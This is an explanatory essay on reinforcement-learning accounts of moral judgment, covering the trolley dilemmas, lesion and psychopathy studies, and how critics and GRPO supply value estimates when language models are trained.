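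Model-free learning explains the pressing. Suppose a pellet was worth 1 to the hungry rat, and the temporal-difference rule has raised the stored value of pressing to 1. Feeding the rat makes a pellet worth 0, but the stored value stays at 1 because the rat has not pressed the lever since. Only further presses that produce unwanted food would lower it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first press would lower the value to 0.5 and the second to 0.25.

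A model-based learner instead stores the fact that the lever produces a pellet, along with the pellet's current value. It calculates the value of pressing when it has to choose, gets 0, and stops at once. Rats also do this under other conditions, so they seem to have both kinds of learning.

Planning takes a lot of computation. An animal that can take four actions at each step and looks five steps ahead has 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences to compare. With stored values, it compares only four numbers. Each number is the value of an action in a particular setting, so swinging a hammer can have a good value when the target is a nail and a bad one when it is a shin.

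### Two verdicts on the footbridge

Cushman and Crockett applied this distinction to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people find this acceptable. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. About 90 percent of people think this is wrong, even though it also kills one person to save five.

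Psychologists call the refusal to push deontological because it is based on the action itself, and the choice to save the five utilitarian because it is based on outcomes. The psychologist Joshua Greene had earlier explained the two responses as a conflict between an emotional reaction against pushing and controlled reasoning about the numbers. Cushman thought this too crude, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't make a person want to save the five unless they care about them. Both responses therefore involve value, and they differ in whether the value belongs to the action or to its predicted outcome.

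Some invented numbers show how this produces two verdicts. Suppose a child shoves other children three times, and each time the result has a value of −8 for the child, because the victim cries and an adult is angry. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value of pushing a person goes from 0 to −4, −6 and then −7. Flipping switches has no such history, so its stored value is 0. When the grown child predicts outcomes, each death counts as −1. Crockett's account adds an action's stored value to the value of its predicted outcome.

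| Choice | Value of predicted deaths | Stored value of the action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| Do not push | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Flip the switch | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Do not flip | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The person refuses to push and agrees to flip. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts the difference d between two sums into the probability of choosing the better option, which gives a 5 percent chance of pushing and a 98 percent chance of flipping. The −8 for a shove measures how strongly the shove taught the child to avoid pushing, and does not mean that a shove is worse than a death.

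The sum also implies that the person would push if enough lives were at stake. With nine people on the track, refusing would have a value of −9, while pushing would still have a value of −8. An absolute prohibition on killing would rule out pushing however many lives were at stake, and no average of finite outcomes could produce such a prohibition.

Few adults have pushed anyone from a height, so the account works only if people can learn stored values in other ways. Cushman supposes that they learn them by watching others and hearing what happened to them. Ayars calls the evidence for this tentative, because some brain-imaging studies of people watching others receive rewards found prediction errors in the relevant region and some did not.

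Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third influence, a fixed reflex to hold back when something bad seems likely. She compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an action. This account helps explain why people object less to a bystander flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor under the heavy man than to a bystander pushing him, even though he dies to save the same five people in both cases. Crockett proposes that children learn that pushing brings tears and punishment, while flipping a switch has no such history. Physical contact may also lead people to expect screams and blood, which would strengthen the reflex.

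### Pretend murder

If the aversion belongs to the action, people should feel it even when they know the action is harmless. Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder*, tested this with 108 people. One group performed five pretend attacks on a research assistant or a doll. They hit the assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under his trousers), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun into his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements that didn't simulate an attack, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

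The experimenters measured resistance to blood flow, which rises when blood vessels narrow under stress. While people waited to act, it rose by an average of 75 units in those about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Attacking and watching involve the same imagined victim, so the reactions should be equal if people worry only about the victim. The attackers' larger reaction suggests that people are also averse to performing the action itself.

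Reported negative feelings, however, rose about equally in those who attacked and those who watched. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a bodily reaction to harmful acts than of a distinct feeling that they are wrong. Attackers may also have been more anxious because they were performing in front of an experimenter, although the harmless movements controlled for part of this.

Cushman and colleagues also tested whether the reaction predicts moral judgment. In a first experiment, also with 108 recruits, people counted backward by sevens under pressure and then considered throwing one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. Those whose blood vessels narrowed more found this less acceptable (a correlation of −0.31 among the 51 people with usable data). The link disappeared when people could answer only yes or no. In the pretend-attack experiment, people with stronger reactions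 were again less willing to sacrifice one person for several, but the group that had performed the attacks judged the dilemmas no differently from the others.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to separate aversion to actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, from aversion to outcomes, such as seeing a football player break a leg. Only aversion to actions predicted rejecting the sacrifice of one person to save several. *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman 2013) argues that people judge others by drawing on their own aversion to doing the same thing. Ayars points out that moral rules could instead cause the aversion, since people with strict rules against harm may dislike anything that resembles breaking them, including a scene with a stage knife.

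### Learning to spare a stranger pain

These studies measure aversions that people already had, whereas Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) observed people as they learned, in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. Thirty-six participants each made 272 rounds of choices in a brain scanner, half to avoid electric shocks for themselves and half to avoid them for a stranger. They had only waved to the stranger, wearing a glove to hide their identity. At the end of the session, the participant and the stranger each received 10 percent of the shocks that the participant had accumulated for that person.

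In each round, the participant first chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own colored zone, but about 30 percent of the time it led to the other zone. Inside the zone, the participant chose between two more pictures, one of which might bring a shock. The chances of a shock drifted, so participants had to keep learning.

The rare switches of zone distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it led to yellow, and a shock followed. A model-free learner now avoids A, because A came before the shock. A model-based learner chooses A again, because the shock followed the yellow zone and A is the better way to avoid that zone.

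People used a mixture of both strategies. Lockwood and colleagues estimated a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is purely model-based. It averaged 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. The difference came mainly from rounds after a shock. When they had just hurt the stranger, people were more likely to abandon their first picture, even if the shock had followed a rare switch. In the separate regression analysis, however, they were no less model-based for the stranger. Neither strategy would have avoided more shocks than the other in this task.

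In the ventral striatum, which tracks reward prediction errors, the signal for an unexpected shock or escape was about the same whether the stranger or the participant stood to suffer. In the stranger's case, the prediction error therefore depended on what happened to someone else, whereas Haidt's perfectly selfish creature would have had no reason to learn from shocks to the stranger.

The account also predicts that people who rely more on stored values will be more reluctant to harm one person for the sake of several. If the footbridge calculation used a weight like Lockwood's, a person would push only when the weight on model-based values was above 7/11, or about 0.64. Participants who relied more on model-free learning to avoid harming the stranger rejected such harm more strongly, with a correlation of 0.37. With 36 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.62, and Lockwood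 and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Another of their results does not fit Cushman's account, which ties model-free learning to how an action feels to do. Participants judged how wrong 23 violent actions would be, and the researchers worked out whether each person's judgments depended more on the victim's suffering or on how unpleasant the action would feel to do. Model-free learning was associated with sensitivity to suffering. Lockwood and colleagues reply that a model-free learner reacts directly to recent outcomes, and in their task the outcome was someone's pain. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the task measured quick reactions to recent harm and not a settled aversion to a type of act.

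People may also put less effort into planning for strangers. Lockwood and colleagues think this unlikely, because choices for the stranger took as long as choices for oneself and differed only after shocks, but they do not rule it out. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026) lends the idea some support. Its 92 participants earned points for themselves or for an anonymous person in a task where planning paid off. When choosing for the other person, they planned less, their model-free learning was slower, and they earned an average of 624 points, compared with 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller in people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. A study by Navidi and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in planning for self and others, but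 the other person was in the room. So the shift toward model-free learning may be specific to harm, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one small experiment.

### Ayars's objections

Ayars accepts that people learn aversions this way. She doubts that such aversions can explain deontological judgments.

Her main example is Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a café again. But he does not think that other people in cafés are doing wrong, and he would not feel guilty if he went back. Similarly, in the pretend attacks, smacking a doll against a table made people's blood vessels narrow, but they surely did not think it immoral. A stored value can explain why someone dislikes an action, but not by itself why they think nobody should do it.

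Ayars suggests that the missing element is a rule. People may condemn an act when they both see that it breaks a rule and feel an aversion to it. This would explain a finding by Greene and colleagues that physical force makes a sacrifice seem worse only when the harm is intended. Cushman could accept this combination, because stored values would still supply some of the force of a moral judgment. But his account would lose its main attraction, which was explaining moral judgment through ordinary learning without assuming that people have complex moral rules. Miller and Cushman's idea that people imagine doing the act themselves does not solve the problem either, since Sam could imagine sitting in a café, feel dread, and still not blame the customers.

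Ayars also argues that the judgments vary too little to come from experience, because people with different experiences would then judge differently. Nearly everyone condemns the push, including children as young as three. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screens, so one might expect men to condemn the push more, but in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several. The study also found little difference between cultures, religions or levels of education, although exposure to violence varies widely. If the judgments did come from experience, someone who grew up without seeing violence should be willing to push. That seems implausible, though Ayars notes that nobody has tested it.

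If moral aversions are stored values, the type of push should matter as well. A light nudge seldom hurts anyone, so nudging a man who is already standing at the edge should seem less wrong than shoving him, but Ayars doubts that it does. Greene and colleagues found that people objected just as much when the bystander used a long pole instead of his hands, though that is an unusual way to push someone.

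A defender can reply that a little experience is enough. In the invented example, one bad shove leaves the two footbridge options tied at −5, and two make the person refuse to push. Every later bad shove moves the stored value closer to −8 without changing the decision, so people with 2 bad shoves and people with 200 would agree. This reply works only if pushing ended badly for almost everyone. If a child's shoves were mostly play, with an average outcome of −3, the value of pushing the man would be about −4, and the child would grow up willing to push him.

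Newer evidence shows that moral choices do change with experience. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people across four experiments a series of 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. Participants read the outcome of each choice. For one group, choices based on weighing costs and benefits always turned out well and following the moral rule turned out badly. For the other group, the outcomes were reversed.

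In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52 to 68 percent in the group where it worked and fell from 56 to 44 percent in the other group. The first group also agreed more afterward with sacrificing some people to save others. In a later experiment, this effect carried over to a seemingly unrelated study about two hours later among people who had learned about the two strategies in general.

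This answers Ayars's request for evidence that a person's history changes their moral judgments, but it does not support Cushman's explanation of how. In the second experiment, models of model-free learning best described only 10 to 13 percent of participants. Most seemed to learn how likely a strategy, or acting at all, was to turn out well. Participants' reactions to imagined harmless acts, such as firing a prop gun, did not change. Maier and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiments to separate the two kinds of learning. Thirteen short stories might also be too few to shift an aversion people had built up since childhood.

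Ayars's last objection concerns intention. People judge it worse to bomb civilians in order to win a war than to bomb a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, even if the same number die. Cushman explains this by proposing that a plan that uses harm as a means includes "harm a person" as an intermediate goal, and that pursuing this goal has usually ended badly, while diverting a train has not. Ayars replies that this is the wrong comparison, because the person who diverts the train also knowingly harms someone. Cushman therefore has to show that intended harm has led to worse outcomes in the past than harm people foresee but do not intend.

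She considers two ways to fill the gap. People might store values only for goals and not for side effects, but she finds little evidence for this. Cushman and Adam Morris had shown that people store values for reaching a result, not just for particular movements, but the results in their experiments were both goals and foreseen effects. Alternatively, intended harm might bring more punishment than foreseen harm. But a child who pulls a toy off a shelf, knowing that the other things on the shelf will fall and break, gets into trouble too. Foreseen harm is excusable only in rare cases, when the good outweighs it and can't be achieved any other way.

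This objection does not apply to Crockett's account, because it explains the difference through planning. She suggests that people stop following a line of thought when it reaches something bad, which researchers call pruning. If the five lives saved count as +5 and the one death as −1, both plans are worth 4 without pruning. In the side-track case, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches of the plan, so pruning removes only the death and leaves +5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes only through the man's death, so pruning at the death removes both and leaves 0. The pruning idea comes from research on planning in general, and Crockett offers it as a possible explanation of the moral cases. If it is right, the intuition about intention comes from incomplete planning rather than a stored aversion.

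### What the number leaves out

The model-free rule stores a weighted average of the outcomes that followed an action in a given setting. If R₁ to Rₙ are those outcomes and the value starts at 0, it is

Q = α[Rₙ + (1 − α)Rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²Rₙ₋₂ + …]

With a learning rate α of 0.5, the latest outcome counts for half, the one before for a quarter and the one before that for an eighth. Three outcomes of −8 therefore give a value of −7. The learner can store only this value, without a record of each shove.

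The average does not show who suffered. Suppose one child's shoves made other children cry, while another child was only scolded for shoving. Both could end up with a stored value of −7 for shoving and feel the same reluctance on the footbridge. If adults then stopped scolding, the second child's next two shoves would have no bad results, and the stored value would shrink to −3.5 and then −1.75. The first child would still see tears, and that child's aversion would grow. Concern for others and fear of punishment can therefore look identical until circumstances change.

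A stored value doesn't record why the action was bad. This may help explain why people sometimes condemn an act but struggle to say what is wrong with it. For example, many condemn consensual sex between adult siblings even when they accept that it harms nobody. If the judgment comes from a stored value, people who want to justify it have to look for a harm afterward. But incest is an imperfect example, because evolution probably supplies part of the aversion, and Ayars thinks people may be applying a rule about purity.

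Discarding the reason for a moral aversion makes judgment quick, and it can be sensible. Lockwood and colleagues point out that predicting what strangers want is hard and that nobody can check the prediction directly. Crockett suggests that rules about actions help people avoid trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Greene, by contrast, argues that such intuitions mislead in unusual cases.

When an action that usually harms people starts to help them, its stored value is out of date. Suppose a medical student assigns a value of −7 to cutting someone with a knife, and each successful operation gives a reward of +4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to −1.5 after the first operation and 1.25 after the second, so the student performs both despite an aversion. A model-based learner would approve of surgery as soon as it learned what surgery does. The student might also treat the operating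 room as a new setting with its own value, in which case the old aversion would matter less.

Crockett describes how a person can correct the value without repeating the action, by imagining the action and its results and learning from them as if they had happened. Two vividly imagined operations would move the student's value from −7 to 1.25. Stored aversions are therefore more flexible than the sated rat suggests, but the person has to think of imagining the action, and the correction is only as accurate as what they imagine.

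The opposite failure is harder to notice because no unpleasant feeling prompts anyone to reconsider. Cushman and colleagues warn that new or ordinary actions, such as signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb, may cause terrible harm without triggering any aversion. Signing the order is physically much like signing for a parcel, so a value stored for the movement would not make anyone hesitate.

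## What people lose when emotional learning is damaged

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can dull a person's feelings about many kinds of choice while leaving intelligence largely intact. If feelings work as a learned value signal, we would expect people with this damage to make bad choices even when they think clearly, and to have trouble learning what hurts others.

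### Elliot and the somatic-marker hypothesis

The best-known patient is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot and scientific papers call EVR. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) recounts his history. He was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgery for a brain tumor damaged his vmPFC on both sides. He then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganized, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner and moved in with his parents. Yet his scores were normal or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. Sutskever's example of a man who lost his emotions is probably based on this case.

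Elliot could also still reason about right and wrong. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, includes one that tested him on moral dilemmas when he was 40. His answers fell between the middle and highest of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral reasoning.

Damasio explained such cases with the somatic-marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When something turns out well or badly, the body reacts, for instance with a faster heartbeat. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, the vmPFC learns and stores the link between the situation and the reaction. A similar situation later triggers the same kind of emotion, usually without repeating the bodily change, and this biases the person's choice. On this account, patients with vmPFC damage know what might happen but have no feeling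 about it to guide them.

A somatic marker would therefore do much of what a stored value does, since it summarizes earlier outcomes and is available when the person chooses. Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara added that the vmPFC matters most for emotions that come from thoughts and memories. A patient with vmPFC damage might still jump at a snake on the path but feel little when thinking about one.

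### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced a card game in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* to detect in the laboratory a problem that ordinary tests had missed. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards, each from one of four decks. Every card pays money, but some also carry a loss. The totals below follow from the ordered list of cards in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

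| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | $250 | $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $400 | $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from decks A and B to decks C and D, while patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing A and B. In a 1997 version, the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players' skin conductance began to rise before they took a card from a bad deck, but the patients' did not. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that the patients did respond to wins and losses once they happened. In temporal-difference terms, they registered the reward r but seemed to lack the forecast V when they chose.

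Bechara's group also reported that healthy players made good choices before they knew which decks were better, and concluded that unconscious markers could guide them. Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged this in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They asked players more probing questions and found that most knew a good deal about the decks. Bechara (2005) accepted that simply asking people what they know is a poor way to identify unconscious knowledge, but pointed out that the new study had tested no patients and measured no skin responses.

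The same study found that players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Bechara took this as support for his hypothesis, because something has to turn knowledge into action and emotion could do it. This version of the hypothesis is easier to defend and fits Elliot, who knew more than he acted on. But the finding shows only that knowledge is not enough to produce action, not that emotion supplies what is missing.

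Another criticism concerns the order of the cards. After eight cards, deck B has paid twice as much as deck D, but the ninth card brings a very large loss. A player who has come to prefer B must then change their mind. Patients with vmPFC damage also do badly in other tasks when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. They could therefore fail the gambling task because they are slow to revise a value, whether or not they lack a bodily warning. Deck B also loses only once in ten cards, so a player who mainly wanted to avoid frequent losses would like it as much as D.

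Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also lower scores, though perhaps for a different reason. A study of 344 patients found that poor performance on the gambling task was most strongly associated with vmPFC damage, while problems with planning and control were associated with damage to other frontal areas. Schneider and Koenigs also describe patients with vmPFC damage who had inconsistent preferences among foods, colors and famous people. When they preferred X to Y and Y to Z, they chose X over Z less reliably. These simple choices involve little risk and no obvious gut feeling. The results support the idea that the vmPFC helps maintain learned values, but they don't show how much of its work depends on emotion.

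### Moral judgment after damage in adulthood

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six people who had vmPFC damage on both sides, acquired as adults. For comparison, they tested 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage outside the main emotional areas. The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Using interviews and reports from relatives, a clinician who did not know the hypotheses rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

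The patients answered much like everyone else on 18 scenarios with no moral content and 11 that involved only indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person. They differed on 13 of the 21 scenarios that involved harming someone directly. The other eight, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, were easy for healthy people, and every patient rejected the act. The 13 where they differed set a terrible act against a larger benefit, such as smothering one's baby to save a group of people, and the patients accepted the act more often than everyone else each time.

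In those 13 scenarios, the odds that a patient would accept the act were 4.7 times the odds for healthy people and 5.4 times the odds for people with other brain damage. At the first ratio, if 30 percent of healthy people accepted a sacrifice, about 67 percent of patients would. The study included only six patients, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, Lloyd and colleagues count five studies that found the same shift after vmPFC damage, although one reused these six patients.

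Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on rules they still knew, one against harming people and one for saving as many as possible. In the easy cases, the only reason for the act was selfish. In the hard cases, the two rules conflicted, and the patients lacked the emotional reaction that usually leads people to refuse.

Cushman's theory of stored values offers a similar explanation. In the footbridge example, brain damage that weakened the stored value of pushing from −7 to −3 would make the person willing to push.

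But two other findings about vmPFC damage count against this explanation. In one study, patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of, much like the sated rat that keeps pressing its lever. In another, patients had trouble learning which deck of cards paid better but could still learn which of two hand movements did. These results suggest that the damage spares the stored values of actions and impairs the use of predicted outcomes. If so, patients should be more reluctant than other people to push the man, but they are less reluctant. These studies do not settle why. Choosing between hand movements may be too simple to test a moral aversion, or the aversion may attach to the victim rather than the movement.

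Patients with vmPFC damage still have emotions. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. These patients refused unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. One later study found that such patients responded normally when experimenters induced different moods. The clearest losses are in guilt, empathy and embarrassment, the feelings most closely tied to other people.

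Damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the ability to imagine scenes, may have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and had stronger skin responses. This fits the view that emotional arousal strengthens the refusal to harm. But only five patients took part, and another study found that 12 people with hippocampal damage judged such dilemmas normally.

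### Damage in early childhood

Steven Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999 on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage, one at 3 months old and the other at 15 months. Greene and Haidt (2002) write that the two lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes physically aggressive, all without apparent remorse. Patients like Elliot, by contrast, are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. Both young adults had reasonable IQ scores, stable homes and siblings who behaved normally, so neither low intelligence nor upbringing easily explains their conduct.

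Patients injured in childhood did poorly on the gambling task and, unlike patients injured as adults, had failed to learn many ordinary moral norms. Their moral reasoning was at the lowest of Kohlberg's levels, where people think of right and wrong mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Lloyd and colleagues note that this level is typical of children under nine.

In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave the 50 scenarios from the 2007 study to a larger group of people with early brain damage. Eight had vmPFC damage by about age 16, and nine had early damage elsewhere in the brain. Taber-Thomas's team compared them with the six patients from 2007, who were injured as adults, and with 12 healthy people (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*).

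People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged before age five were the most willing to accept selfish acts that broke moral rules, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014). People injured at school age were the next most willing, while those injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

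When a minor wrong would help someone else, however, such as lying to save people from physical harm, patients with early damage approved about as often as everyone else. Taber-Thomas and colleagues conclude that these patients recognize other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests.

The researchers think that the vmPFC helps children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child's reaction and perhaps hears from a parent. With a working value signal, the child becomes reluctant to grab again. Someone whose vmPFC is injured in adulthood has already learned this and keeps the lesson. If they are right, affect in childhood is partly like a score that engineers use only in training, because it can influence later choices after it is gone.

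But adults with this damage mainly keep the ability to judge simple cases. Elliot's life fell apart although he could reason about moral dilemmas. In experiments with money, people with vmPFC damage shared less with anonymous partners and were less likely to repay a partner's trust. Damage in adulthood can also impair new moral learning. In one study, four patients injured between the ages of 40 and 59 were slow to change their opinion of a person's character after learning that the person had behaved badly. So affect seems more important for acquiring moral responsiveness than for retaining moral knowledge, but people may still need it to act on what they know.

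This comparison between early and late damage is based on very few people. The two patients from 1999 lacked factual knowledge of norms as well as guilt, so they may have had broader trouble learning about social life. Anderson and Tranel (2009) later confirmed that early prefrontal damage causes substantial social impairment, though outcomes varied. They did not find such impairment after early damage outside the frontal lobes. Lloyd and colleagues note that studies of early damage usually score the reasons people give, while studies of damage to a particular area usually score their choices. Taber-Thomas and colleagues avoided this mismatch by giving every group the same scenarios, though what people say about an annoying boss may differ from what they would do.

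Brain damage also rarely affects emotion alone. Patients with vmPFC damage sometimes have false memories and have trouble imagining future events. They also look less at people's eyes when judging facial expressions, and they judge expressions better when experimenters tell them to look there. A child with the same habit might learn little from a playmate's distress because they don't notice it, even if they would respond normally when they did. Researchers can switch off selected value-related neurons in a language model, but a tumor or stroke is much less selective. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) point out in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that one brain area takes part in many psychological processes, so evidence that an area is involved must be combined with evidence about what it was doing.

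### Psychopathy and learning from others' distress

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines a lack of guilt and empathy with manipulative, impulsive and antisocial behavior. Most people with psychopathic traits have no visible brain damage, so studying them is a separate way to test the same idea. The psychologist James Blair proposed that other people's distress normally acts as a punishment that teaches children to avoid causing it, and that this process fails in psychopathy.

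Taber-Thomas and colleagues found some support in a reanalysis of an earlier study of prisoners. Prisoners with psychopathy accepted selfish violations more often than other prisoners did, a pattern similar to that of the patients with early vmPFC damage, though the cause could be different.

More direct evidence comes from tasks in which people learn by trial and error to earn rewards for someone else. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning whilst learning to help others* reports an experiment in which 152 adults learned to win rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. The researchers estimated a separate learning rate for each condition. People with more of the core psychopathic traits, such as a lack of concern for others, learned more slowly when the other person benefited. However, the participants were members of the public with mild traits, and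 those who learned more slowly could have cared less about the reward and so paid less attention.

Some studies have found learning problems even in tasks that involve no one else. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested two groups of 43 and 55 students on a task with rewards and punishments. Students with stronger psychopathic traits did as well as the others overall, but when they avoided an expected loss, the positive prediction error changed their later choices less.

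Other findings are hard to explain by a single deficit. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* reports that callous and unemotional traits are mainly associated with poorer learning from punishments and losses, while learning from rewards is less affected. Some studies find that people high in psychopathy are slow to change when a choice stops being rewarded, yet more likely than others to switch after a rewarded choice. Few of these experiments used another person's suffering as the outcome, so they provide only indirect evidence for Blair's idea.

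The fault may also come before any learning. *Own Pain Distress Mediates the Link Between the Lifestyle Facet of Psychopathy* reports that people's distress at their own pain helps explain the link between an erratic, impulsive lifestyle and how much distress they think pain causes others. People who are little bothered by their own pain may see little harm in causing pain to others. Their value function could then learn normally, but from a reward signal that barely reflects what happened to the victim. This explanation is incomplete, because the link involves the impulsive side of psychopathy and not the lack of guilt and empathy that Blair wanted to explain.

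## Value estimates inside trained AI systems

A language model can also lose a value signal after learning from it, because engineers normally keep the policy when training ends and discard the critic, the network that estimated value while the policy learned. Any value estimate that affects the finished model's choices must then be inside the policy.

### How a critic trains a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. As *Le Critique* (2026) explains, the critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of a token. This number estimates the score the finished text will get. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

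Suppose the critic's estimate for a reply is 0.9 and the reply scores 0.7. The advantage, which is the outcome minus the expectation, is −0.2. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × direction that makes the chosen text more likely

Because the advantage is negative, the policy becomes less likely to write that text again. In a toy policy with two equally likely replies and a learning rate of 1, this update lowers the chosen reply's probability from 50 to 45 percent. If the critic's estimate had been 0.4, the same score would have given an advantage of +0.3 and raised the probability to 57 percent. Momentary happiness in the gambling experiments depended on expectations in much the same way.

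The critic learns from the same result. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes the usual method of shrinking the squared gap between the estimate and a target. Here the gap is 0.2, so training moves the estimate from 0.9 toward 0.7.

A critic can also assign credit within a reply. Suppose a model sets up a math problem correctly, then makes a mistake and reaches a wrong answer, which scores 0. The critic's estimate is 0.6 at the start, 0.6 after the setup and 0.2 after the mistake. Engineers can compare each estimate with the next one (bootstrapping) or with the final score.

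| Step | Estimate before the step | Advantage, using the next estimate | Advantage, using the final score | Advantage, using a group average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Slip | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Carrying on | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Bootstrapping puts most of the blame on the slip and none on the setup, but only if the critic's estimate drops when the slip occurs. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics often fail to track changes in value within a response, though they do distinguish one response from another. If the estimate stayed at 0.6 throughout, bootstrapping would put the whole −0.6 on the last step, after the mistake. A person who winces just after a cruel remark gets better information about what went wrong than this critic provides.

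### Training without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in the last column of the table, works without a critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If six of ten attempts are correct, the average is 0.6. Every token in a correct attempt gets +0.4, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.6, even those that set up the problem well. The standard version also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 (*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, 2026).

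A group average is a kind of expectation, but it summarizes little experience because it covers only the current attempts at one problem. A critic's estimate draws on what the critic has learned from earlier problems.

By June 2026, methods without a critic had become the default for language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). One reason is that a critic is typically as large as the model itself, which doubles the memory needed. Another is that long chains of reasoning are hard to evaluate midway. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel recalled DeepSeek's point that the value of an intermediate step is hard to learn because a model may have a wrong idea, go back and change course. Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected value functions to be used in the future, "if not already."

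Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to bring critics back. *Le Critique* gives the critic information that the policy cannot see, so that its estimates become good enough to make the critic worth using. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability of earlier critics to how engineers updated the policy, not to the critics themselves. Its experiments used the estimate of a frozen critic from a math training run as the only reward for further training. When that estimate served as a continuous score, performance rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell back. Other researchers kept the group average and added finer credit. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge compares successful and failed attempts to find the passage that made the difference, and the tokens in that passage can earn extra credit.

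The largest comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. With more attempts per update, GRPO caught up with PPO that relied lightly on its critic and often overtook PPO that relied on it heavily. GRPO needed more attempts on longer and more complex tasks. This fits Sutskever's view that a value function mainly makes learning more efficient. As of late 2026, critics are an active research topic but not standard, at least in published work. The leading companies disclose little about how they train their newest models.

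### Reward as a training signal

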